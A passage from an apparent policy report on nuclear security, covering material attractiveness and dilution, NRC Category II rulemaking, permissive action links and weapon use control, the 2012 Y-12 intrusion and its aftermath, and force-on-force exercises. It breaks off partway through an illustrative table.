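The spent fuel standard describes an obstacle for people who lack a reprocessing plant, but a state that has one can routinely recover plutonium from used fuel. Bathke and colleagues insisted on separating the two cases for this reason. Physical protection is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs, while a state that wants to divert its own material already controls the guards. Against a state, dilution mostly gives international inspectors more time to notice the diversion.

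### Radiation as protection

Material is "self-protecting" if its radiation makes it too dangerous to handle without heavy shielding or remote equipment. The traditional benchmark was a dose rate of 100 rem an hour at one metre. After a technical review, Bathke and colleagues used 500 rad an hour at the same distance. This is roughly five times as strict, since a rad and a rem are about equal for the penetrating radiation from used fuel.

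The idea assumes that thieves care about surviving. A fatal dose of radiation usually takes days or weeks to kill, and an attack may last only minutes. If attackers are ready to die, radiation protects the material mainly by forcing them to deal with massive containers and by making the material harder to process afterwards.

The protection also fades, because after the first years much of the penetrating radiation from used fuel comes from caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. A dose rate of 1,000 rad an hour would fall to around the newer benchmark in about 30 years, but nearly all of the fuel's plutonium-239 would remain.

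Reprocessing removes the protection at once, because it separates the plutonium from the most radioactive waste. For most of the products Bathke and colleagues studied, the dose rate hardly affected the score. This loss of protection may matter more in the coming years, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed a streamlined path for licensing reprocessing facilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026).

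### Removing the material from a site

Removing material from a site prevents its theft there. In 2012, for example, the National Nuclear Security Administration finished removing all Category I and II material from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which then no longer needed guards and vaults for it.

Consolidation's main advantage over dilution is that it doesn't require guessing how skilled the thieves are at chemistry. It also leaves fewer vaults to guard.

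But the material still exists, and a successful attack on the site that receives it could have worse consequences. The material is also more exposed during transport. If several sites send Category II lots to one place, the combined stock may reach Category I, so the receiving site has to be ready to protect Category I material before the first shipment arrives.

### How much credit should the rules give?

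The argument for giving credit is that guards and money are limited. If a site protects low-grade residues as heavily as weapon components, it has less left for the components. The Department of Energy applies this reasoning in its table, which keeps level D material out of Category I.

The main objection is that a capable group could reverse the dilution. Atz and Fratoni (2024) warn in *Attractiveness of Fissile Material in Nuclear Wastes from Different Fuel Cycles* that nuclear wastes may be more vulnerable to diversion by such groups, and that recovering the useful material chemically is "not an insurmountable challenge". Bathke and colleagues concluded that none of the reprocessing methods they had examined justified weaker physical protection.

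Both sides agree that dilution slows thieves down and requires them to have some technical skill. They disagree about whether to rate material as it is stored or as it would be after purification. The answer should depend partly on how soon a site would notice a theft. If purification takes three months, the authorities have up to three months to search when an alarm sounds during the theft, but no time if the site discovers the loss at an inventory six months later. A lower rating for diluted material is therefore much easier to justify at a site with reliable detection, and hardest to justify against an insider who removes small amounts unnoticed.

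### The NRC's long attempt

The NRC has spent most of two decades on this question. Its security rules for Category II material date from 1979. In September 2009 its chief executive asked the commissioners for early direction on a "graded material attractiveness approach" (Borchardt, 2009, *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*). The staff also wanted to turn more than 50 security orders issued since September 2001 into general rules (Rivers, 2014, *Material Attractiveness and the Part 73 Rulemaking with a Focus on RTRs*).

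By January 2015 the staff had finished the technical case for a rule in which attractiveness and dilution were critical. Harris and Rivers (2016), in *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, explained that the same material would get equivalent protection whatever kind of facility held it. The commissioners then changed course several times, as the NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2025) records:

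- In April 2016 they told the staff to suspend work.
- In August 2018 they told the staff to resume, but only to write the post-2001 orders into the rules. Attractiveness was no longer part of the project.
- In 2019 the staff recommended dropping even that. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Mulls Terminating Special Nuclear Material Security Rulemaking* (2019) quotes their finding that the narrowed rule was "not cost justified".
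- In August 2021 the commissioners rejected the recommendation and asked for a full range of options.

The NRC staff returned to attractiveness in their options for enhanced security. Their slides, *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material*, have separate headings for "moderately dilute" and "highly dilute" material. According to *Status Update on SECY Option Paper for Enhanced Security* (Reed, 2023), the staff were asking whether a new rule would make requirements more predictable and consistent. They were also reconsidering the radiation level that exempts material from some requirements. In May 2025 they still expected to send the commissioners a paper that year.

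The NRC finally proposed a rule in June 2026, as part of a much larger package called *Modernizing Security Requirements*. Companies that hold Category II material could make their protection "commensurate to the attractiveness of the material". They would have to detect intruders promptly, delay the theft of material in bulk and analyse the conditions at their own site. The commissioners could add or remove requirements for a particular facility according to its risk.

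The proposal also addresses a gap in the security measures for Category II material. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. It developed no specific measures for Category II because only research reactors and similar facilities held Category II quantities at the time. Those facilities agreed to extra precautions individually.

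The Department of Energy and the NRC give very different amounts of credit for low enrichment, and new reactor designs have made that gap more important. Many of these designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel but stays below 20 percent. The Department of Energy's table puts uranium below 20 percent in level E, which never rises above Category IV, but the NRC proposed new Category II rules with this fuel in mind.

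The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticized the package as a whole but called the stronger protection for HALEU a "bright spot". The improvement may be smaller than that suggests. The NRC says every current Category II licensee already has a security plan that meets the proposed objectives, so the change would mostly affect new licensees. The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026.

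### Sabotage needs a separate answer

Low attractiveness is a defence against people who want a nuclear explosive. It does little against saboteurs who want to scatter radioactive material, because they don't need to purify it. Diluting plutonium with inert material doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium that could contaminate the surroundings.

The intense radioactivity that makes used fuel hard to steal also means it can do great harm if someone disperses it. The Department of Energy's table never places highly irradiated material above Category IV, yet this material may be one of the most dangerous sabotage targets on a site. A planner who looked only at the theft category would badly underprotect it against sabotage.

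The rules for civilian reactors reflect this difference. The NRC designed its stricter rules for power plants to protect used fuel from sabotage. It considers the less demanding Category II and III rules acceptable for fresh fuel until the stricter rules apply.

The 1997 draft manual likewise had a separate strategy for sabotage, which could range from denial to containment to limiting the consequences. Order 470.7 ranks assets by the consequences of either loss or sabotage, so a site can't rely on the theft table alone. Removing material helps against both theft and sabotage, at least at the site it leaves.

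## Can a captured weapon be made useless?

Thieves who steal a complete nuclear weapon may still be unable to cause a nuclear explosion with it. Designers can fit it with locks that prevent arming without a code, and with systems that ruin essential parts. This is the strictest form of denial of task because it works even after the thieves have the weapon, wherever they take it. Immobilizing a truck only keeps its cargo in place until help arrives.

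Officials call these measures use control. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines it as measures that allow "timely authorized use" while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation.

### American weapons on allied aircraft

Officials became concerned about this in Europe, where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its allies to use in a war. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the storage sites with Harold Agnew of Los Alamos. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew remembered an airbase where German fighter-bombers carried American weapons, and he thought the German pilots had virtual control over them. Ross Anderson writes in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in his textbook on security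 engineering, that the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. In Anderson's chapter, the sentry answers that he would shoot the pilot. In The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*, he doesn't know, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bombs, reasoning that bullets would probably disable them. The details are uncertain because Agnew told the story years later. Shooting the bombs would be a crude form of disablement. Denial of access could not solve the problem, because the pilots were supposed to be sitting in aircraft with the weapons attached.

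President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further weapons deliveries to allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. A military task force under General Earle Partridge studied the deployments. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of an Archive article, reports that the task force thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate but recommended further steps to keep anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces.

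### The decision of June 1962

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the available locks, then called permissive links. Wiesner's memorandum, attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), listed four things a link might be meant to do, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
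3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon unusable after an organized group or a foreign power has seized it by force.

Only the last of these is about capture, and Wiesner said the existing equipment could not fully achieve it. Achieving it fully would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the link. He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from acting on their own.

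Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for a crash programme:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Planned completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missile warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
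| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | Option 4, plus weapons on American systems in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth. More than half of its cost was for weapons assigned to American forces, so he was not worried only about allies. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced links. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme that status.

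The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that a crew of three fired from a recoilless gun. Wiesner called it a particularly difficult problem because of its size and because troops might take it close to the front. Both would presumably also have made it easier to capture. The weapon remained in West Germany until 1967.

### From combination locks to coded switches

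Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock. For these bombs and for short-range missiles, crews would also keep a part needed for arming in a separate safe that could destroy its contents. Attackers who seized the weapon would still lack that part.

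These devices became known as permissive action links, or PALs. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the prescribed code. Most modern American PALs include a switch that works with multiple codes.

Later PALs also limited how many wrong codes a person could enter before the device locked. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes and a thief can try one every 10 seconds. Without a limit, he would find the right code after about 58 days on average. With a limit of ten tries, his chance of ever guessing it is 1 in 100,000. But the limit only stops guessing, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, claims only that PALs "delay" unauthorized people from achieving a detonation.

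Strategic forces also use codes outside the weapon. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from higher command to launch, and bomber crews need one to use their bombs or cruise missiles. These controls mainly guard against crews acting without orders.

### Command disablement and active protection

A PAL leaves the weapon intact, so anyone who has the code can use it. Command disablement damages the weapon instead. According to the Pentagon's 2020 handbook, a person activates the system, which then disables essential components by non-violent means. The Department of Defense (2000) said this destroys the weapon's ability to produce a "significant nuclear yield".

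Command disablement gives troops an option when they are about to lose a weapon. American planners expected that an invasion would quickly overrun parts of West Germany, where a unit might have had no time to move its weapons. The unit could have disabled them and left them behind without giving the enemy a working bomb. But someone has to recognize the danger and act before the attackers take over, which guards can't do if they are killed in the first minute of an ambush.

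An active protection system detects an attempt to reach a weapon's critical components and automatically damages or destroys them, so it doesn't depend on the guards. Some computer hardware similarly erases its secret keys when someone opens it. But a faulty sensor or a mistake during maintenance could ruin a weapon when there is no attacker. With command disablement, a person can first check whether the attack is real.

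Neither system is on every American weapon, according to the handbook, and the public doesn't know which weapons have them.

### Four possible outcomes

"Disabled" can mean several things, and the differences affect both the thieves and the owner.

| Outcome | What the thieves have | What the owner can do after getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon refuses to work | An intact weapon without its code | Check it for tampering and return it to service |
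| It is too damaged to work without a rebuild | A weapon with ruined essential parts | Send it back to a factory |
| It is destroyed | Wreckage, possibly contaminated | Clean up and account for the material |
| It still contains usable material | Plutonium or enriched uranium for another device | Find all of the material |

Disabling a captured weapon can't replace guards, because usable material can remain. A lock or a broken component does not change the plutonium inside, and even a wrecked weapon may leave pieces worth collecting.

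Disabling a weapon gives guards more time to contain the thieves and recapture it, much as they would if nuclear material were stolen. The thieves would have to take the weapon apart and build a new device, which could take a long time and requires skills that many groups lack. A foreign government with its own weapons programme would have much less trouble.

Destroying a captured weapon violently could scatter plutonium, and a saboteur might want that to happen. Disabling it non-violently better fits the Pentagon's aim of preventing contamination, though saboteurs who hold the disabled weapon could still try to scatter its contents.

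Official policy reflects these limits. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) counts the theft of a nuclear explosive as "deliberate unauthorized use", even if the thief never sets it off. It also requires measures to help recapture a weapon inside a site or recover it outside.

### Always and never

American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when needed and never explode through accident, error or malice, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons*. These demands conflict because anything that can block an unauthorized use can also block an authorized one.

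Suppose each control wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 authorized uses and fails to stop 1 in 20 attackers. If three such controls work independently, and the weapon needs all three to release it, then:

Authorized uses blocked: 1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

Attackers who get through: 0.05³ = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

With the extra controls, the owner loses about two more weapons in every thousand than with a single control, while the attackers' chance of success falls by a factor of 400. Most people would accept the extra controls given these invented figures. But real controls are unlikely to be fully independent, because a skilled attacker who knows how to defeat one may know how to defeat the others.

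Failures on the owner's side can be linked too. A faulty lock disables only one weapon, but if a code never arrives, none of the weapons that need it can be used. If an enemy's first strike cut off headquarters, a whole base could have permission to use its weapons but be unable to arm them.

The armed services raised objections of this kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. They put readiness first and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given what the forces there had to be able to do. Officers also feared that the locks would malfunction in a crisis and that they would lose their independence. Sandia, which developed the locks, first called them "prescribed action links". "Prescribed" later became "permissive", partly because that sounded less restrictive to the military.

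Wiesner replied to Kennedy that the equipment was simple, and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. He treated readiness as a separate question. Getting the numbers to the troops was a problem of communication and management, which could be very simple or very complex depending on which level of command held the numbers and whether the numbers varied by weapon. If necessary, he added, the President could let the American officer guarding the weapons hold the number, which would restore the readiness of 1962.

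That answers the readiness objection, but it also returns control to what it was in 1962. Wiesner wanted the links to restrain troops during "high tension or actual military combat", which is when commanders would be most likely to ask for the codes early. The protection a PAL gives therefore depends heavily on who holds the code and when they release it, which an outsider can't learn from the lock's design.

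The locks also benefited the services, because the United States could spread its weapons more widely in Europe, and they would be harder for an enemy to destroy or capture all at once. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an article about its documentary, describes the history as a "push and pull" between policy, technology and operations. The debate then turned to long-range missiles in the United States, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had studied a feasibility report.

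Stein and Feaver's 1987 history of PALs, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, treats the locks as a response to several dangers, including accidents, terrorists, and allies or battlefield commanders acting alone. These dangers require different protections. A simple lock may be enough to restrain a commander who has hours to act and superiors to fear, but terrorists with a stolen weapon could spend weeks trying to defeat the lock.

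### Current policy

The Department of Energy issued new versions of its two main use-control orders on 5 August 2026, the day it approved Order 470.7. Use-control requirements remain more centralized than the physical protection requirements in Order 470.7. A classified attachment sets a minimum delay time and a longer goal for use-control equipment, so officials judge this equipment partly by how much delay it provides, as they do walls and containers.

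The department requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. It publishes no such probability for deliberate misuse. One likely reason, apart from secrecy, is that engineers can estimate how often lightning or fire will strike, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point.

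Every weapon delivered to the military must have use-control features. Under a weaker requirement, the design of new and refurbished weapons "should" itself prevent deliberate misuse, to the extent set out in the classified attachment. The Department of Energy concedes that "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". Controls should be upgraded when a weapon is significantly refurbished, so older ones may stay in service for years.

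The department also requires more ambitious research into technologies that would make unauthorized use impossible unless someone remanufactured the weapon. Any new option must delay or deny use at least as well as the current non-violent disablement systems. If the research succeeds, a thief would need something like a weapons factory to use a stolen weapon. The public orders don't specify how close the laboratories are to this goal.

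The orders also cover the "always" side. "Denial of authorized use" means an unauthorized act that would keep a weapon from working for its owner. It includes making people believe that critical parts are faulty, so saboteurs could do damage just by casting doubt on a lock. Contractors must secure their supply chains against malicious parts and check stockpiled weapons for altered use-control devices. When a control that improves security might harm safety or reliability, they must document the tradeoff and have someone at the appropriate level decide.

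Outsiders can't judge how well these measures work, because the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) restricts information about both the designs and their weaknesses. But the public rules require contractors to have use-control features working only from the earliest practicable point in assembly until the latest practicable point in dismantlement. Before and after that, the parts have no such protection, so the site has to rely on its vaults, procedures and guards.

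## What did the 2012 intrusion at Y-12 show?

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes components for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It holds no finished weapons, so use controls can't protect its stock, and the site depends on its buildings, alarms and guards. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through its fences at night and reached the outer wall of its main uranium store. They did not try to get in, so their protest tested the alarms and guards but not the building.

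### A new home for the uranium

For decades Y-12 kept its uranium in ageing buildings. POGO (2006) counted five above-ground buildings that held enough highly enriched uranium for weapons. The opening statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2004) described the Energy Department's nuclear sites as old, above-ground plants with too little open space around them. Guards at such a site have little time to stop attackers between the fence and the uranium. POGO reported that Y-12 could not meet even the 2003 design basis threat, and that Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman waived the requirement.

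The replacement was the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Design of the Uranium Storage Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2004) traces it to a 1998 decision. The original design was a concrete bunker covered with earth on top and on three sides. NNSA then let its contractor, BWXT, redesign it as a larger building with no earth cover. NNSA expected four advantages from the change, but the Inspector General disputed all of them.

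| Expected advantage | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Lower lifetime cost | At least $25 million more to build, and up to $3.6 million a year more for guards |
| Better security | Sandia reviewers in 2001 considered both designs adequate but the earth-covered one more effective |
| Easier to adapt to a larger threat | The site would have to add guards in proportion to the threat, and NNSA had not analysed how the earth-covered design would adapt |
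| Less risk of construction delays | The new foundation would take twice as long to build as the original one |

The new design needed up to four times as many guards. In terms of the timing model for vaults, earth adds to the attackers' work even if no one responds to the alarm, but a building that relies on guards loses much of its protection if they arrive late.

NNSA agreed to re-examine cost, schedule, safety and security before any major earth-moving, but it rejected the $25 million estimate and expected the review to confirm its choice. It had also partly addressed security by spending a year improving the design after the 2001 review. Sandia looked at the improved design in December 2002 but did not compare it with the earth-covered bunker. The auditors could therefore show only that NNSA had no evidence that the final design was stronger than the bunker, not that it was weaker.

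NNSA went ahead with the above-ground building and finished construction in 2008. During construction, it dropped an additional delay barrier of a kind used elsewhere on the site. One official later defended the omission by citing the building's strength, while others blamed the budget.

### The night of 28 July 2012

The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. They cut through four layers of fences in the dark, according to Judge Kethledge's ruling on their appeal, *United States v. Walli* (2015). At the building they spray-painted slogans, hung banners and crime-scene tape, splashed blood, struck a corner with small hammers and sang hymns. They did about $8,000 of damage at a site with a planned security budget of about $150 million that year.

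The alarms worked, but the next step, finding out what had caused them, failed. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), the building itself had three fences around it, and staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off there.

An officer posted inside the building, next to where the protesters came in, checked the area with a movable camera. Policy allowed officers to use such a camera for this purpose only if it was locked in position. The camera showed the protesters cutting a fence, but the officer did not notice them. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. A second officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

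Officers also heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. They told investigators that these workers often arrived after dark without warning. NNSA doubted this explanation. The office that supervised the plant's shifts confirmed that crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said the guards' employer helped approve such work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

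A supervisor finally sent a guard by calling him on a mobile phone, although the site's rules called for encrypted radio, which everyone on duty could have heard. The guard told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He stayed inside briefly to take a call, then got out without drawing his weapon or securing the area, and let the protesters fetch things from their backpacks. They offered him bread and read him a statement. A supervisor arrived and took control, and the site went into lockdown while tactical teams and armoured vehicles searched for other intruders.

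The protesters had enough time at the wall to decorate it and sing, but the Inspector General did not publish how long they were there or how long the guard took to arrive after the first alarm. Without those times, outsiders can't calculate how late the response was.

### Alarms nobody believed

Operators at Y-12 had learned to expect false alarms. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), the record of a September 2012 hearing, Representative Loretta Sanchez said there were hundreds of them a day. At 200 a day, there would be about 1.5 million in 20 years. If the site had one real intrusion in that time, an operator who dismissed every alarm would almost always have been right.

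A recent upgrade had made this worse. Y-12 was replacing its security system with Argus, which Lawrence Livermore had developed, but kept the old sensors and wiring cabinets to save money. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports that Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when it came into use. By October 2011, operators had listed almost 200 problems with Argus, including 36 that were critical to its operation. Project managers put off fixing them until after the changeover and asked security officials not to raise them at daily meetings.

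Cameras could have helped operators sort real alarms from false ones, but Y-12 did not treat camera repairs as urgent. It rated cameras "security significant", one step below "critical". The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, and Pantex, the weapons plant in Texas, put its cameras in that class. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told the department's Office of Inspector General that the site allowed 5 to 10 days even for critical repairs, and later conceded that this was a goal rather than a rule. Staff who tested equipment checked only that it sent a signal, and they missed a broken feature on one device. If the feature had been working, it would probably have detected the protesters before they reached the building. Nobody knew how long it had been broken.

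Instead of repairing equipment, the site could use a "compensatory measure", such as sending a guard to check each alarm in an area with a broken camera. One such measure may be a sensible stopgap, but at Y-12 they accumulated. Managers received a list of faulty equipment every day, yet nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Neile Miller, NNSA's second in command, told Congress that compensatory measures were often cheaper for the contractor than repairs.

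The substitutes for broken equipment also depended on guards, and Y-12 was cutting back on guards. In December 2011, NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. The guards' employer ended nightly patrols inside buildings, reduced its roving patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs.

### Two contractors and a distant overseer

B&W Y-12 ran the plant and maintained its cameras and alarms, while a separate company, WSI-Oak Ridge, employed the guards who relied on them. WSI raised many concerns about the new security system and recommended delaying parts of it, but the decision was up to B&W's project manager, who judged that many of the problems did not affect the protection of the uranium.

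NNSA could have settled such disputes, but its officials at the site believed they no longer had the authority. Under a new system, contractors largely assessed themselves, and one official said he had been told not to evaluate how they did their work. According to Sanchez, B&W wrote the first draft of its own performance review for 2011. B&W received a rating of "excellent" for security, which contributed to a $51 million fee.

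Independent inspectors had reported more mixed results. A classified inspection in 2010, which the Washington Post described after the intrusion, had found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. Another inspection, in May 2012, found that the site had a high probability of detecting intruders. That finding covered only the alarm system, whose sensors did detect the protesters. But an alarm gives guards more time to respond only if someone checks it.

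### Would the building have held?

Whether denial of access failed depends on where access begins. GAO defines it as hands-on access to the material, and the protesters never reached the uranium. If the site counted reaching the building's wall as access, then denial of access failed. Denial of task is harder to judge because the protesters only wanted to protest at the wall, and the building could not obstruct that task, which they completed.

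In either case, the guards can't take credit for the outcome. The protesters stopped where they had meant to stop, and surrendered.

Sanchez saw a "silver lining" in the strength of the new store, which she called "extremely robust" in contrast to a nearby 60-year-old building. Some evidence supports her view. Sandia's reviewers had found the design adequate even before NNSA improved it, and the store had an armed post inside. Guards might also have responded faster to a real attack, because they would be less likely to mistake gunfire for maintenance than light hammering.

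Michael Turner, the subcommittee's chairman, thought a real attack under the same conditions would have been "an absolute catastrophe". He may be right, but nobody tried to break into the store, so the intrusion provides almost no evidence about how long it would have resisted. Three people with small hammers reached the wall and it survived, but neither fact is evidence of how strong the wall is.

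Sanchez's view leaves out response time, which the timing model includes. In the earlier invented vault example, the guards stop the attackers 8 minutes before they would finish. If staff spend an extra 10 minutes working out whether the alarm is real, the guards are 2 minutes too late, even though the building is just as strong. The delay grows if the first guard arrives but does not engage the attackers.

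A strong building can make up for a slow response only up to a point, and the public doesn't know how strong this one is or how slow the response was. In 2004 the auditors had criticised the store's design for relying more heavily on guards than the earth-covered bunker would have. Guards were part of what failed in 2012, which makes Sanchez's reading less comforting.

The guards are hard to judge partly because treating every intruder as a terrorist risks killing peaceful protesters. The protesters had crossed zones where guards could use lethal force, and Sanchez was also relieved that no guard had killed the nun by mistake. The first guard's restraint may have saved lives, but he had not searched anyone or secured the area, so he could not have known that restraint was safe.

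### Removals and a new contract

NNSA suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 for 15 days while the workforce retrained, which was much more disruptive than the damage to the building. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the plant manager had retired 12 days after the intrusion (*DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013). Six senior executives of the two contractors retired or lost their posts, and five guards were dismissed, demoted or suspended without pay. NNSA reassigned its own chief of security and the most senior federal security official at the site.

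The first guard to arrive, Kirk Garland, lost his job that August. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* argued that he was the only person who had done his job, since he apprehended the protesters. That is generous, given the Inspector General's description of his conduct at the scene. But Garland had 30 years' experience at weapons sites and was not responsible for the six-month-old camera fault, the false alarms or the delay in sending him. Turner also complained that more senior people had been able to retire or change posts.

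NNSA quickly put the guards under B&W's contract so that one company would be responsible for both people and equipment, even though NNSA's earlier analysis had found that a combined contract would probably cost more. It also gave B&W 30 days to explain why it should keep the contract, as Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported. For the next contract, which would cover both Y-12 and Pantex, NNSA barred the winner from subcontracting security, which would keep the guards under direct federal oversight.

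### The Finan task force and other reviews

The new contract addressed the split at the site, but Turner pointed to a similar split in Washington, where NNSA and the rest of the department each had an office that set security policy and checked compliance. Brigadier General Sandra Finan led a task force assigned to review NNSA's model for overseeing its contractors and how it organized security at headquarters.

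In written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, Poneman blamed the intrusion partly on the same model. NNSA had let contractors accept security risks on the government's behalf without effective federal review, and some of the policies it had written to replace the department's were less strict or too vague. NNSA agreed to stop using them in place of the department's rules. Poneman rejected the explanation that excessive regulation had caused the failure.

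The department also ordered inspections of every Category I site within 12 months, including mock attacks and tests with little or no notice. Soon after the inspection at Y-12 began, an inspector riding in a patrol vehicle found a copy of a written test that guards were due to take the next day, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The inspectors had to rewrite the test. Officials had emailed it to the contractors for comment on whether the questions suited Y-12, but had not included detailed instructions for keeping it from the people who would take it. The Office of Inspector General saw this as another sign of weak contractor governance.

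An earlier test at Y-12 had also been compromised. In January 2004 the Inspector General reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of a mock attack before the exercise. The site's test results from before 2012 therefore deserve some caution, including those that had given it a reputation as one of the best in the complex.

### The prosecutions

Prosecutors first charged the three with misdemeanour trespassing and damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, the government dropped the trespassing charge and accused them of sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them of both sabotage and property damage. The judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months and Rice to 35.

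On 8 May 2015 a federal appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one and upheld those for property damage. The sabotage law required intent to interfere with national defence, which Judge Kethledge took to mean the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself. The court held that cutting fences and delaying a shipment were not enough. The government argued that the protesters knew they would disrupt the plant, but it did not claim that the 15-day shutdown had affected the nuclear arsenal. Kethledge also rejected its argument that they had diverted the guards, writing that "responding to intrusions is what guards do".

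He contrasted the case with two earlier ones in which protesters had reached the covers of missile silos. Y-12 had no weapons to launch, whereas the missiles in those silos had to be ready to launch within 15 minutes of an order, so even a short disruption could weaken the country's defences.

The court also threw out the sentences, including those for property damage, and sent the case back for resentencing. According to Global Sisters Report's *Appellate court reverses Oak Ridge Plowshares sabotage conviction*, all three left prison on 15 May, after prosecutors did not oppose their release.

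### Changes at Y-12 since 2012

Y-12 fixed the most visible faults quickly. Within 24 hours it reclassified its cameras as critical, and it soon began installing more barriers around the store, but one of the repaired cameras broke down again within days.

The deeper problems with Y-12's security system persisted for years. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in August 2015 that Y-12 had finished its security upgrade on time and within budget, at a cost of more than $50 million, but had left much of the old equipment in place. From May 2012 to July 2014, more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled in an average month were false or nuisance alarms. Irrelevant features such as parking lots had cluttered the operators' maps. Nearly half of the significant problems with the system remained unresolved.

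A review by the site had estimated that a complete solution would cost about $300 million, though NNSA officials told the auditors that the true cost was unknown. Until the money came, Y-12 planned to make up for the faults with extra staff, another compensatory measure but on a larger scale.

By 2026, Y-12 had a new perimeter detection system, which Sandia helped build, and a smaller protected area to watch. The new system should help with worn-out sensors, but it doesn't guarantee that operators will believe an alarm or that someone will repair a camera promptly.

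Order 470.7 now leaves decisions about accepting security risks to federal officials, which closes the gap that Poneman had criticised. But it also gives contractors more say over their own requirements and tests. At Y-12 in 2012, federal officials had relied on a contractor's assessment of itself, so how well the new arrangement works will depend on how closely officials check the plans they approve.

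## What do mock attacks and computer models show?

The Department of Energy uses mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, and computer simulations to test whether a site like Y-12 could stop real attackers. It keeps most of the results classified, and the public knows about many of the failures only because insiders described them.

### How an exercise works

In a force-on-force exercise, a site's guards fight a mock attacking team that uses the weapons, equipment and tactics in the design basis threat. Military special forces or guards from other sites usually play the attackers, and laser equipment simulates gunfire. Controllers run the exercise and tell both sides about events they cannot stage, such as explosions.

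*Security Flaws Exposed at Nuke Lab*, a TIME article by Zagorin (2008), describes the usual exercise at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, based on a former senior officer's account. Mock attackers try to enter the "Superblock", the buildings that held the laboratory's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Once they are in, exercise staff time them to see whether they can hold their ground long enough to build a dirty bomb or an improvised nuclear device. The attackers may instead try to escape with the material. An exercise can test denial of task only if it continues after the attackers reach the target.

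The same exercises can produce very different scores under the two strategies. Suppose a site runs ten, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Exercises | Denial of access | Denial of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the attackers before they reach the target | 5 | Success | Success |
| Attackers reach the target, but guards stop them before they finish | 3 | Failure | Success |
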